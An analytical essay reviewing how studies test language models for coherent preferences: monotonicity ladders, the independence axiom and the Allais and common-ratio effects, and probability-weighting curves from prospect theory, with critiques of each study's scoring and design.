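A model that never chooses the ladder item is harder to detect. Suppose a model rejects any option that mentions religion whenever the alternative doesn't. It would pass the strict monotonicity test on the religion ladder. It might also rank all seven rungs correctly, because its rule doesn't apply when both options mention religion.

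The coin-flipper has the same true win rate on every rung, but its observed rates differ by chance. If no two observed rates are equal, all 5,040 possible orderings are equally likely and only one rises at every step, so the coin-flipper has a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing. With 20 trials per rung, ties are common and count as passes, which raises that chance to about 1 in 550.

A model that is indifferent between two options may always answer "A" or may answer at random. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models stick to one letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option that was, but it made a real choice when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. On a ladder where every rung was about as good as the alternative, a model that always answered "A" would get full marks, while an equally indifferent model that answered at random would get almost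 none.

Noise also penalizes models that do respond to improvements. If a true win rate rises from 50% to 55% between two rungs, 20 trials on each will show a lower win rate on the second about a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues limited this noise by using temperature 0, where a model that doesn't reason first gives nearly the same answer every time, so its 20 trials are closer to two questions asked ten times each. They found that win rates were mostly close to 0 or 1 and described the models as committing decisively, but temperature 0 can produce that pattern even when a model's scores for the two answers are nearly equal.

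The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, seems to have benefited from flat curves. It was monotone on 80.1% of its curves, but only 58.0% of all its curves had a significant trend, so at least 22% passed as monotone without one. Most of those must have been flat or nearly flat, because with 20 trials per rung, an option that is never chosen on the first six rungs and is chosen in just two trials on the seventh already shows a significant trend. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus's average curve is notably flat. They also tested whether knowing the rung improved predictions of answers left out of a statistical fit. For Opus with reasoning, it did on 85% of the ladders, the lowest share of any configuration.

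The paper doesn't report what share of curves were monotone and also had a significant trend, but its figures set limits. For Opus with reasoning, the share is at most 58.0%. For GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning, it is at least 58.6%, because 20.5% of curves weren't monotone and 20.9% had no significant trend. For Nemotron without reasoning, it is at least 61.5%. Opus would therefore lose first place if a pass also required a significant trend.

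Flat curves also complicate the finding that reasoning helps. In all six models, reasoning lowered the share of curves with a significant trend. If a curve must meet both conditions, the published figures still imply that GPT-5.4 Nano improved with reasoning, from at most 25.3% to at least 35.0%. They don't show whether the full GPT-5.4 improved, because its share was between 18.5% and 41.3% without reasoning and between 24.9% and 58.6% with it.

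A coherent chooser can produce a flat curve. If the alternative were a cure for cancer, it should never choose ten minutes of happiness, however intense, so its score would be zero on every rung. We can't tell from such a comparison whether the model notices improvements.

### Who decides which rung is better

Language models both wrote and checked the ladders. GPT-5.5 did three checks on each of the 146:

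1. It compared every pair of rungs in both orders and had to pick the higher one at least 95% of the time. 123 ladders passed.
2. It judged ten times whether each step up the ladder changed only the intended property. Nine ladders passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones.
3. It ranked all seven rungs at once and had to recover the exact order. 109 ladders passed.

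Exactly 100 ladders remained after all three checks, but the second check was very lenient. Under the published thresholds, a step counted as seriously suspect only if all ten verdicts went against it, and a ladder failed only if at least four of its six steps were seriously suspect, so a ladder with three such steps could stay in. Only nine ladders passed outright, so at least 91 of the final 100 had inconclusive verdicts.

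A drop in the win rate could come from a flaw in the ladder. Rung 4 always has the original short wording, while Opus wrote the other six. In the happiness ladder, rung 3 is a long sentence about mild, low-key happiness, and rung 4 is a short statement that a human is happy. GLM's win rate first dropped between those two rungs. One example proves little, but a tester could check whether drops cluster around rung 4. They could also write each rung in several ways and average the results.

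Another drawback of using models as judges is that they may share ideas about what is better. Opus was both an author and a test subject, and GPT-5.5 judged ladders used to test its GPT-5.4 relatives. Ajayi and colleagues have a good reply, because each tested model also ranked the rungs itself. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 agreed with every pairwise ordering on 85 of the 100 ladders. Even if all its monotone curves came from those 85 ladders, at least 31% of the curves on those ladders would still have failed. So its answers when comparing rungs with outside statements often conflicted with its own direct rankings.

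Across all models, though, only 54% of these direct rankings were perfect. It would be fairer to score each model against its own order, or only on the ladders it ranks consistently.

### Scoring response and order together

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a graded test that penalizes flat curves. They told each model to maximize its points in a game where it picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought an unwelcome consequence, such as deletion or reduced computing power, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 brought free time. They tested eight models on six consequences, for a total of 48 combinations, and asked 50 times at each intensity.

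Mikaelson and colleagues graded each combination on statistical significance, the size of the effect and the shape of the curve. Only five combinations (10.4%) showed what they call meaningful preference coherence, and 26 (54.2%) showed no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 never changed its answer as the threatened cut in computing power grew. They put it in the lowest category, though it would have had a perfect score for strict monotonicity. Neither grade seems right, because a chooser told to maximize its points can coherently ignore the threat, but its answers give no evidence that it weighs anything against the points.

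The combined grades also hide strong responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the three points to never taking them as restrictions on its capabilities grew. The researchers still graded this as a weak trade-off because the change wasn't smooth enough.

The effect size also depends on where a model switches, because it compares average behaviour at intensities 0 to 5 with average behaviour at 6 to 10. When the threat was deletion, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each made one clean switch. Opus switched as soon as the intensity rose above zero and had an effect size of 0.58, while Sonnet switched between 4 and 5 and had one of 2.89. This gap reflects how intense a threat each model tolerated and doesn't show which was more coherent.

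It would be better to report two numbers for each curve:

response = win rate on the top rung − win rate on the bottom rung

order = response ÷ total movement, counting rises and falls alike

The curve with one small dip has a net rise of 0.80 and a total movement of 0.84, so its order score is 0.95. A steadily falling curve scores −1. A flat curve has a response of 0 and no order score, so it can't raise a model's average for order. Choosers that pick at random average close to zero on both response and order. Because sampling noise adds movement to a curve, a tester should compare each order score with those of simulated choosers whose true win rates never fall.

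The outside statements should also be close enough in value to the ladder that the model rejects the bottom rung and chooses the top one. The right statements may differ between models, and the tester can find them with a short first round of questions. If a model rejects every rung even against terrible alternatives, the tester can conclude that it never chooses the ladder item.

A test of dominance between sums of money can't replace a graded test. A model choosing between $10 and $5 sees both numbers and only has to pick the larger. Comparing two levels of the same option is similar. Models score close to 100% on that, and all twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's study got full marks for dominance. In a graded test, the model sees one level at a time and has to weigh it against something of a different kind.

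Ajayi and colleagues excluded money because only the amount changes, but that would make it a good control. Hardly anyone doubts that $500 is better than $100, and the rest of the sentence can stay the same. If a model chooses the money over a used bicycle less often when the offer rises from $100 to $500, neither the wording nor the assumed order of the amounts can explain the drop.

A rerun on the newest models would need a different protocol, since testers can't set several of them to temperature 0. Their answers are likely to vary more between trials, so a strict monotonicity test would count more random dips in how often an option is chosen as failures. A lower score than GPT-5.4's wouldn't necessarily mean less coherent choices.

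## Choices between gambles: the independence axiom

A chooser can rank gambles transitively, and pick each one more often as it improves, without maximizing expected utility. It must also satisfy the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two gambles must not change when both are mixed in the same way with a third. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of questions that test the axiom.

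| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First question | A: 3,000 for certain | B: an 80% chance of 4,000 |
| Second question | C: a 25% chance of 3,000 | D: a 20% chance of 4,000 |

The second question offers the same prizes as the first, but each chance of winning is a quarter of what it was. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 80% of participants chose A over B, and 65% chose D over C. At least 45% therefore chose both A and D, switching from the safer option to the riskier one.

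Expected utility forbids this switch. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, preferring A to B means

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

and multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000)

which is a preference for C over D. It makes no difference how much someone values the two sums. We can also picture a draw in which one ticket in four lets its holder pick between A and B. If she would pick A after winning, she should also pick A when asked before the draw, and picking A before the draw amounts to C.

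Economists call the switch from A to D the common-ratio effect. It is closely related to the Allais paradox, or common-consequence effect, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues give an example in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. The first choice is between 17 francs for certain and a gamble with a 15% chance of 23 francs, an 80% chance of 17 and a 5% chance of nothing. The second is between a 20% chance of 17 francs and a 15% chance of 23. The second choice removes an 80% chance of 17 francs from both options, so an expected-utility maximizer who takes the safer option in one choice also takes it in the other.

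### Noise or preference

Noise can make people appear to violate the axiom. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility but occasionally slips, picking A over B 80% of the time. Dividing both chances by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four. If her noise stays the same size and has the same form as a language model's sampling noise, she picks C over D only 59% of the time. When she answers each question once, she picks A and D 33% of the time but B and C only 12%. A model that answers with one token would do the same if its scores tracked expected utility.

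McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking for valuations. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, a participant would state the certain amount exactly as good as B, then the prize for which a 25% chance of winning is exactly as good as D. An expected-utility maximizer would give the same number both times. The valuations of 900 participants showed no systematic common-ratio preference.

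Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that valuations are noisy too. Under some of the same assumptions about noise, average valuations can take almost any value, even if everyone maximizes expected utility. They prefer to count a violation only when more than half of the answers favour A and more than half favour D. By this stricter standard, the noisy chooser above does not violate the axiom, because she still picks C 59% of the time, but Kahneman and Tversky's participants do, because only 35% picked C. Of 143 earlier experimental designs, 41% show the common-ratio effect by this standard and 7% show the reverse. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each occur in 10%.

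Pooled answers from different people can still suggest a violation when there is none. Suppose 70% of people really prefer A and C, and 30% prefer B and D. The larger group always picks A but mistakenly picks D half the time. The smaller group mistakenly picks A one time in three but always picks D. The totals are then 80% for A and 35% for C, as in 1979, though nobody's preferences violate the axiom. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that allows for this much error almost never detects real violations. When they simulated choosers whose preferences do violate the axiom, such a test rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while their own test rejected it in 9,727.

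The strongest evidence that the effect is real comes from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, who tested each person separately. They asked 115 students in Zurich about each pair of gambles 11 times and timed the answers. Using the response-time method that had revealed genuine cycles in people's choices, they identified a preference in about 90% of cases. Across three common-ratio problems, 9–14% of participants preferred the gamble to the sure amount, but 52–65% preferred the riskier option once the chances were scaled down. The common-consequence effect was smaller and appeared in two of three problems.

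Whether the effect appears also depends on the prizes and probabilities. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the paradox "fragile". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one, and tends to reverse when the risky gambles split the probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities on one chooser constructed to violate independence. Only 383 produced the common-ratio effect, and in all of those the sure amount was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the gamble's average payoff. A tester who picks prizes and probabilities at random will therefore miss most violations, whether the subject is a model or a person.

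People may switch partly because gambles are hard to evaluate. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, found that people show well-known lottery anomalies even when the payments are certain but split up to look like lotteries. If difficulty is part of the cause, a chooser that can multiply reliably should switch less often.

### How Tak and colleagues test the axioms

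Tak and colleagues built tests for four axioms, with "A", "B" and "Indifferent" as the permitted answers. These are their sample items.

| Axiom | Choices | What counts against the model | Told to maximize money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, in both orders | Refusing to compare, or changing its answer with the order | No |
| Transitivity | Tell a lie that saves a life, tell the truth and someone dies, or stay silent and someone dies, two at a time | A cycle | No |
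| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | Switching back and forth as p rises | Yes |
| Independence | $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of each, with $10 otherwise | A changed ranking | Yes |

The tests covered open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, most of them small. They compared Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B with its instruction-tuned version. The reasoning models satisfied the axioms more often throughout. Prompting Qwen3 to act out an emotion, or adding an emotional signal to its internal activations, lowered its scores modestly, and stronger interventions lowered them more.

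Tak and colleagues conclude from these scores that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded." This conclusion is too strong, because the models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study did well on transitivity and dominance without reasoning first.

Some of the sample items are also very easy. A model that always saves the life can't form a cycle on the transitivity item, whichever it chooses between silence and truth, because it chooses the lie both times the lie is offered. The continuity item tests value monotonicity, since it checks whether the model keeps choosing the gamble as the chance of $30 rises. Dominance is enough to answer the independence item, because $30 is better than $20 at the same odds. Someone who switches from A to D on Kahneman and Tversky's questions would still get the independence item right.

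### Passing by arithmetic

The more serious problem is the instruction to maximize monetary gain, which appears in both the continuity and independence items. It gives the model a utility function, so the model only has to calculate. In the continuity item, the gamble is worth 10 + 0.2 × p dollars on average, so the model should switch when p passes 50.

A model that follows this instruction would also pass Kahneman and Tversky's test. B is worth 3,200 on average and A 3,000, while D is worth 800 and C 750, so the model picks B and D. Dividing each chance of winning by four divides both averages by four, which doesn't change their order. The same is true of the Allais example, where the riskier option is worth 0.05 francs more on average in both choices. A chooser who correctly computes expected money and picks the option with more of it never violates independence, whatever the numbers.

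The gain from reasoning on these items may therefore come entirely from better arithmetic, since a model in reasoning mode can write out the multiplication instead of having to get the answer right in one token. Tak and colleagues say they gave the instruction because they needed to know in advance which gamble the model ranked higher, but they could have asked the model first and built the mixtures from its answer.

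Another experiment by Tak and colleagues shows that dropping the instruction wouldn't be enough. They gave models no goal and had them choose between a sure amount, from $10 to $100, and a gamble worth up to 15% more or less on average. In reasoning mode, Qwen3 4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. Models without reasoning often gambled at nearly the same rate whatever the averages were. Tak and colleagues also estimated how Qwen3 4B weights probabilities. In reasoning mode, it weighted them almost exactly as stated. When prompted to act afraid, it treated even high chances of winning as small.

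Some models are more risk-averse. When a gamble and a sure amount had the same expected value, most of the nine models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) took the gamble in only 11–38% of trials. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) estimated utility functions from models' decisions to accept or decline contracts and found that every model was risk-averse. A risk-averse utility function could produce both results, so neither shows a violation of independence.

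### Unknown odds and prices

Tak and colleagues also tested choices with unknown probabilities. One urn holds 25 red balls and 25 black, and another holds 50 red and black balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing red from either urn wins the same prize, such as $30. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, much more often than people typically do. Olmo 3 7B Instruct did not appear to avoid the unknown urn, but its choices depended mostly on the order of the options.

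Avoiding the unknown urn isn't inconsistent in itself. The model might believe that fewer than half of its balls are red, or it might consider the urns equal and break the tie in favour of the known one. A tester can rule out both explanations by paying $33 on the unknown urn and $30 on the known one, and by asking twice, once with red as the winning colour and once with black. Let q be the model's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. If it maximizes expected utility and picks the known urn both times, then

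q × u(33) ≤ 0.5 × u(30)

(1 − q) × u(33) ≤ 0.5 × u(30)

Adding these gives u(33) ≤ u(30), which is impossible for a chooser who prefers more money. This version would show that no single probability fits the model's choices, whether or not such caution is a fault.

Some of the other results look worse for the models than the axiom scores do. For items such as a mug or a notebook, Qwen3 4B in reasoning mode gave an average minimum selling price of $5.17 and an average maximum buying price of $7.89. A trader who could deal at those prices would make $2.72 on each item by selling it to the model and buying it back. All the models Tak and colleagues tested set selling prices below buying prices, the opposite of the usual human pattern. Qwen3 4B also seemed to need less compensation for a longer delay than for a shorter one.

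### Other tests on models

According to *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), Binz and Schulz found in 2023 that GPT-3 violated the axiom as people do in the common-ratio problem, by giving extra weight to sure outcomes.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 six questions about preferences, repeating each question 100 times. Larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three, Claude 3 Opus to four and Gemini 1.5 Pro to five. Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility helped only modestly.

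Computing averages can't settle one of these questions, because both options have the same average. In the first version, the chooser receives $1,000 and then picks between another $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, she receives $2,000 and picks between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final outcomes: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if the model takes the sure option both times. A model that gambles both times is just as consistent, but they put it in the same "other" category as one that gambles only in the first version.

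*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) used common-ratio and common-consequence questions to study delegation. For each of 267 people, Claude Opus 4.5 was given 13 choices between lotteries and predicted 13 more. It was right 74% of the time, about as often as a standard expected-utility formula (75%), and its predictions matched the formula's 80% of the time. When it was given people's written descriptions of their preferences instead, it was right 71% of the time. For each additional Allais-type reversal in a person's choices, the model's accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower when it was given choices and 4.1 points lower when it was given a written description. A model whose own choices satisfy the axiom may therefore still serve people less well when they violate it.

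### Items that would test preference

A better test would have no stated goal and would use outcomes other than money, with no obvious exchange rate between them. Suppose a model has to choose for a village between a library for certain and an 80% chance of a swimming pool. In a separate conversation, it chooses between a 25% chance of the library and a 20% chance of the pool. To calculate expected values, it first has to decide how much better the pool is than the library. A reasoning model might invent numbers, such as 7 for the library and 10 for the pool. That would be a legitimate way to pass, because using the same numbers in every new conversation amounts to having a utility function.

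Replacing money with something else countable doesn't help much. One of the moral questions from Tak and colleagues is a choice between saving one life for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of saving five and a 75% chance of saving three. Qwen3 4B immediately calculated that the gamble saves 3.5 lives on average. When prompted to act afraid, it did the same calculation and then chose to save one life, although the gamble always saves at least three.

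Replacing the percentages with words such as "likely" would also make calculation harder, but it adds a new source of variation. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that models' choices can change when equivalent words replace numbers.

Leaving out the goal can confuse a model about what it is being asked. When Tak and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model whether it preferred $20 or $30, it reasoned that an AI can't receive money, decided on "Indifferent", and then answered $30. Asking the model to choose for the village avoids this confusion, as long as the question doesn't say what the villagers value most.

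The tester should first confirm that the model prefers the pool to the library when both are certain, then vary the chance of the pool to find where the model switches. Suppose it switches at 70%. If the tester then divides all the chances by four, the model should switch at 17.5%. If it switches at 13% instead, which corresponds to 52% on the original scale, the violation is 18 percentage points. The switching points also reveal a model that always picks the likelier outcome. It would never violate independence on these questions, but it would switch only when the pool became as likely as the library.

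The size of a violation is worth reporting because small violations may not matter. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that changing the mixing probabilities by just 0.02 is enough to reconcile one set of Allais-type choices with an approximate version of the axiom.

Whether some choices violate independence also depends on what counts as an outcome. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that switching from A to D can satisfy independence if the chooser also cares about what she would have won with the other option. Winning nothing may feel worse after refusing a certain 3,000 than when she would probably have won nothing anyway. To see whether this explains a model's switches, a tester could add the result of the rejected option to the description of each outcome and check whether the model's choices change.

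## How stated probabilities are weighted

When people price a gamble, they usually give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published prices from 25 graduate students, which *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* reprints. Each price is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser considers exactly as good as the gamble. The median prices for gambles that paid either $100 or nothing were as follows.

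| Chance of $100 | Average payoff | Median certainty equivalent | Prelec weight × $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $13 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $29 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $45 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | $64 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $86 |

The pattern was the same for losses. The students would pay $8 to avoid a 5% risk of losing $100, but only $84 to avoid a 95% risk.

The last column comes from a formula that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998:

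w(p) = exp(−β × (−ln p)^α)

The stated probability is p, and w(p) is the weight it gets. If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. A lower α bends the curve more, and a higher β lowers the whole curve. The table uses α = 0.65 and β = 1. For a 1% chance, −ln p is 4.61, which becomes 2.70 when raised to the power 0.65, and exp(−2.70) is about 0.067, so the chance counts almost seven times as much as it should. For a 90% chance, the same steps give 0.105, then 0.232, then a weight of about 0.79. With β = 1, the weight is too high below about 37% and too low above it, whatever α is. A chooser with this curve and linear utility makes the common-ratio switch, because she values A above B and D above C.

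Researchers who test language models mostly use Tversky and Kahneman's own formula from 1992:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A γ of 1 means no distortion, and a γ somewhat below 1 gives the curve shape typical of people. The 1992 medians were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* takes its human benchmark of 0.685 from an experiment in Vietnam. In 1999, Richard Gonzalez and George Wu estimated a separate curve for each of ten people and found that individuals vary far more than these averages show.

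### One price, two explanations

Suppose someone values a 50% chance of $100 the same as $40 for certain. If every dollar is worth the same to her, she is treating the 50% chance as if it were 40%. But she might instead weight the chance at 50% and have a utility of x^0.756 for x dollars, since 0.5 × 100^0.756 is about 40^0.756. More generally, a utility of x^r fits her valuation for any positive r, as long as the weight she gives the 50% chance, w(0.5), equals 0.4^r.

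Asking about bigger prizes doesn't help if her utility is a power function, because her price is then always the same fraction of the prize. Asking about other probabilities helps only partly. Under Prelec's formula that fraction is

exp(−(β ÷ r) × (−ln p)^α)

so the tester can work out α, but only the ratio of β to r. A chooser with a low curve and linear utility gives exactly the same prices as one with a higher curve and more caution about money.

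A gamble with two prizes above zero, such as an even chance of $100 or $50, can separate weighting from utility. In the 1992 version of the theory, the weight applies to the better prize and the worse prize gets the remaining weight. She should price this gamble at 50 + 0.4 × 50 = $70 if weighting explains her $40, and at $74 if utility does. The students' median was $71. Their $36 for the plain gamble would imply $68 with weighting alone and $74 with utility alone, so their prices seem to reflect both. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a γ of 0.61 and an exponent of 0.88, give $70.50.

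Another design, which economists call the trade-off method, makes the weights cancel out. The tester finds the amount x₁ at which the chooser values an even chance of x₁ or $10 as much as an even chance of $50 or $20. She then finds the amount x₂ at which an even chance of x₂ or $10 is as good as an even chance of x₁ or $20. Each increase in the better prize makes up for the same $10 loss on the worse one, at the same odds, so the step from $50 to x₁ is worth as much as the step from x₁ to x₂, however the chooser weights an even chance. If both steps are $12, utility is linear in that range. If the first is $12 and the second is $15, extra dollars are worth less as the prize grows. Once the tester knows the utilities, she can work out the weights from the prices the chooser puts on ordinary gambles.

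### Three pairs of gambles

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), the largest recent model study, doesn't separate the two. It gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same three pairs of gambles, once with gains and once with losses. Seven of the models were commercial, seven open-weight, and six intermediate training stages of the Olmo 3 family. Each model answered every question ten times, in both orders and with three kinds of request for an explanation.

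Ge and colleagues compared the choices of models and people with those of a chooser that always takes the higher average payoff. Models trained to reason came close to this chooser, with correlations between 0.86 and 1 among the leading commercial ones. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models, which lack that training, and 0.14 for people. The conversational models also often changed their answer when the options were reordered. In the open-weight families, only the versions trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the payoff maximizer.

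These useful results come from the raw choices, and the fitted curves add little to them. GPT-5.1 had a fitted γ of 0.81 and a utility exponent of 0.87, compared with 0.79 and 0.87 for the human participants. By these estimates, GPT-5.1 weights probabilities as people do, although it almost always chose the higher average payoff and people often didn't.

This can happen because very different settings predict the same choices on these three pairs. In the table below, a value above 1 means option A is better.

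| Exponent and γ | A: 33% chance of 100; B: 34% chance of 96 | A: 80% chance of 5,000; B: 3,500 for certain | A: 10% chance of 7; B: 20% chance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (average payoff) | 1.011 | 1.143 | 0.875 |
| 0.87 and 0.81 | 1.013 | 1.005 | 0.964 |
| 1.33 and 1.16 | 1.019 | 1.325 | 0.918 |

The choices are A, A and B in all three rows. The second row is the main estimate for GPT-5.1, and the third is what Ge and colleagues got for the same model from a more standard version of the formula, which has one parameter for noise and another for how much losses count. The two estimates bend the curve in opposite directions. Even within the main version, the published 95% interval for GPT-5.1's γ, 1.14 to 1.22, excludes the estimate of 0.81. For people, γ is 0.79 in one version and 0.13 in the other, and both versions have the same average error.

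Prospect theory, the account of human choice to which these curves belong, clearly beats a formula based on regret. Ge and colleagues also fitted a simpler version with linear utility and no weighting, but they published only its noise parameter and not how well it fitted, so their results don't show whether prospect theory beats it. For GPT-5.1, prospect theory can't improve on a simpler rule, because the average payoff already predicts the right option every time in the table. No weighting curve could do very well for conversational models, because their choices depend on which gamble comes first and a curve ignores the order. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the fitted numbers as precise.

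### Probabilities learned from a history

A model often has to infer a probability from records. In the other half of the experiment, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when they learn odds from experience.

When given payoff histories, every commercial model moved away from the payoff maximizer. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved more, and the conversational models and most of the open-weight reasoning models moved a lot. The human participants instead came closer to maximizing the average payoff. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the list was probably not the problem.

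The shift could come from a change in weighting, but a history also adds two other sources of error. One is luck in the sample. A 10% chance produces no wins in 12% of 20-draw histories, and a chooser who sees such a history and gives winning no weight has not distorted anything she saw. The problem is worse for the first pair in the table, because the expected payoffs are so close, at 33 and 32.64. Even with 100 draws, the option with the higher expected payoff has the lower average in nearly half of the possible histories. A tester should therefore compare the choices with the frequencies shown, not with the hidden probabilities that generated them.

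Counting errors can also make a model seem to misweight probabilities. A model that misreads 15 wins out of 20 as 12, for example, will seem to give large probabilities too little weight. The tester can check for this by asking, in a separate conversation, how often each payoff appears in the list. If the model counts correctly but its choice still doesn't fit the count, weighting becomes a plausible explanation.

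### Probabilities in words

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* tested seven models on 35 pairs of gambles from the Vietnamese experiment, with 256 answers to each pair. These pairs suit the task better than Ge and colleagues' three because many have two different prizes above zero. The researchers told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason without calculating expected values, and told the other five models not to reason.

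Prospect theory failed the paper's criteria for two of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The criteria require only a modest error and some improvement over a coin flip. A model that loosely followed the average payoff would also beat a coin flip, so the results for the other five don't show that they weight probabilities at all.

The formula also has no separate term for noise. It converts the gap in utility directly into a choice probability, so a model that chooses inconsistently is fitted with an odd-looking utility function. In one pair, the safer gamble pays $40 with a 30% chance and otherwise $10, and the riskier one pays $68 with a 10% chance and otherwise $5. With linear utility and no weighting, the gap is 7.7 and the formula predicts the safer gamble 99.95% of the time. If a model with linear utility picked it only 78% of the time because of noise, the formula would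 need an exponent of about 0.5 to match. The seven models' exponents lie between 0.43 and 0.60. Noise may explain some of that apparent caution, and some of the more extreme values of γ, such as 3.6 for Qwen2.5 7B, which would turn an even chance into 13%.

The second part of the experiment replaced numerical probabilities with phrases. To find the probability a model treated as equivalent to each phrase, the researchers had it choose between, for example, a "likely" win of $100 and a numerical chance of winning $100, and looked for the number at which it was indifferent. The human column comes from earlier work by Belem and colleagues.

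| Phrase | People | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | 83% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| likely | 80% | 5% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| possible | 60% | 5% | 55% | 4% | 4% |
| very unlikely | 10% | 18% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The models ordered the most extreme phrases consistently. The paper describes the whole ordering as consistent, but Qwen2.5 7B valued a "likely" win below a "very unlikely" one. The figures also don't separate how a model interprets a phrase from how it responds to vague odds. For example, GPT-5 Mini preferred a stated 5% chance to a "possible" win. It might interpret "possible" as a remote chance, or it might avoid vague odds, as most of Tak and colleagues' models did when they avoided the urn with an unknown mix. Asking the model to translate "possible" into a percentage would help distinguish these explanations.

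The researchers then replaced numerical probabilities in the original gambles with phrases and fitted the curves again, which changed most of the γ values. When both options used words, γ fell from 0.87 to 0.66 for Qwen2.5 32B and rose from 0.75 to 1.48 for Llama. The researchers conclude that models respond differently to probabilities in words and the equivalent numbers.

However, the words often didn't match the percentages they replaced. For Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" stood in for 10% and 90%. The model's own values for these phrases were 46% and 97.5%, which the researchers scaled down to 32% and 68% so that they added up to 100%. The refitting used the scaled figures, but the model saw a gamble whose two possible outcomes were "somewhat likely" and "almost certain", which can't both be true. The match was much closer for Qwen2.5 14B, where phrases with scaled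 values of 11% and 32% replaced 10% and 30%. Its γ still rose from 0.90 to 1.74. This is the clearest sign that wording matters, but Qwen2.5 14B is one of the two models whose choices the theory didn't fit in the first place.

### Personas and fitted parameters

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* asked GPT-4o to state its certainty equivalents directly, thinking step by step. On the five gambles that open this section, its median answers over 15 runs were $5, $25, $50, $75 and $95, which are exactly the average payoffs. The medians matched the average payoff on nearly all of the 56 gambles from 1992. On a second set that mixed gains with losses, the fitted γ was statistically indistinguishable from 1. The rule "name the average payoff" has no parameters to estimate, yet it explains the answers about as well as a theory with several. Tak and colleagues also found nearly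 linear weighting in a small reasoning model.

The way the question is asked may affect the measured weights as much as the choice of model does. The paper reports that Ross and colleagues had found the reverse of the human curve in GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, with too little weight on small probabilities and too much on large ones. They had asked the models to accept or reject each sure amount in a list. When the later researchers used that list with GPT-4o, its answers about losses were scattered between positive and negative sums, so a curve fitted to them would mostly reflect a misunderstanding of the task.

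The same researchers then told GPT-4o to act out personality traits, using strings of adjectives such as "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy". Openness to experience had a correlation of 0.63 with the utility exponent for gains, as studies of people would suggest. But GPT-4o never became risk-seeking for gains, and the relationship was reversed in GPT-4 Turbo. These results concern utility and loss aversion (the extra weight on losses), so they don't show whether a persona changes how a model weights probabilities.

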